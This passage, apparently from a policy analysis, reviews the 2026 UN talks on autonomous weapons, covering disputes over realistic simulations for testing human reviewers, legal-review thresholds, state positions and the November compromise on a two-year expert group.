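Even a binding duty to run simulations would have limits, because a good result is weak evidence of safety. The American DASH experiments, for instance, could not fully simulate the weather. Simulations can still show a state that its human review doesn't work, because reviewers who approve a strike on a school canteen in a quiet simulation, believing it to be a barracks, are unlikely to do better in the third week of a war.

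At the final session in September, delegates debated a draft that omitted the word "realistic". Australia wanted it back, and Mexico also preferred it, because tests should reflect how unpredictable combat is. Ukraine's delegate said evaluations based on realistic simulations were pivotal and should reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom wanted to weaken the reference to "including, when necessary, within simulations", because a state might have other ways to establish how a weapon will perform.

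The British point is reasonable for a fuse or an engine, which engineers can test on a bench, but the only way to find out what human reviewers do with a wrong recommendation is to give them one. A state could do this by replaying old cases instead of simulating a battle, as long as people took part in the test.

Neither the chair's summary of the adopted text nor Human Rights Watch's account makes clear whether the word "realistic" was restored. In den Bosch described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". Human Rights Watch doesn't list the measures against automation bias among the cuts. Even if both provisions survived intact, institutions would still presume that their overseers are effective instead of having to prove it, as Green found in civilian government.

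The group also debated when a change to an existing weapon calls for a new legal review. The December draft sets the threshold at a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The United Kingdom preferred "material", a term more familiar to the lawyers who do such reviews. Any update that changes how often the software is wrong is material to human review. Reviewers used to one error in ten recommendations would face a different task at one in a hundred, even if their part of the procedure stayed the same.

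### Turkey's reading of the text

Shortly before the adoption, Turkey's delegate told the meeting that the text's references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). He added that they should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, reads the word "must" in the text as restating obligations that a state already has. It also rejects any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data.

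Turkey's statement represents only its own position, but it is largely right about the legal effect. The group's mandate was to formulate elements "without prejudging" the nature of an instrument, and a set of elements doesn't bind anyone. An article on the Lieber Institute's website concludes that the final report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law.

Restating the law can still be useful if it settles disagreement about what the law requires, but states continue to disagree. Russia, which joined the consensus, describes human control as an important element in complying with humanitarian law but says each state may choose the "specific forms and methods of such control". A state that holds this view can endorse all the language on human judgement without changing its targeting procedures.

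### Two more years

The parties met again in November for the convention's review conference. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. By November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. More states supported a weaker commitment. The Red Cross reminded delegates that 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October that called for negotiating an instrument.

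Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations. Austria had already argued that further talks without a negotiating mandate would not resolve the open questions, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia is not convinced that new restrictions are needed and expects autonomous weapons to help forces comply with humanitarian law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico and NPR, that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued talks informally to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats also named the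 United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among those resisting binding rules, while France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

On 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise under which an expert group will "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and report back in 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group can recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding protocol is still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

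A treaty is harder to drop than a policy. The Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm was only departmental policy, and work on it largely stopped under new leaders. But a treaty that obliges states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" would be very hard to break, because a state could always claim to have done what it could. An optional guideline that asked for a detection rate and a false rejection rate would be more useful to a force willing to follow it.

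The United Kingdom resists a treaty but takes the technical questions seriously. It supports including legal reviews in the text, and particularly values that provision for encouraging states to share their practices voluntarily, which could build confidence in their standards. It wants the work to stay within this convention and to draw on military and technical experts. British doctrine already divides one judgement in writing between legal and policy advisers, but it doesn't specify what either may leave to a program.

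Before the September session, ICRC (2026) proposed additions for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Another would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This rule would protect the furniture workshop from autonomous weapons, because the workshop is a military target only if somebody uses it to build drones. But a program could still nominate it as a target, and a commander who approved the nomination in a few seconds would not violate the proposed treaty, although the general duty to take precautions would still apply.

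If the definition stays as it is, the treaty that about 100 states want would leave out systems like Maven and Lavender. The definition might also tempt some governments to put an approval button on an autonomous weapon and call it decision support. The chair's reading offers some protection against this, since the treaty would still cover a weapon that can attack without the button, but not one that must wait for it, even if the person pressing it never rejects a target.
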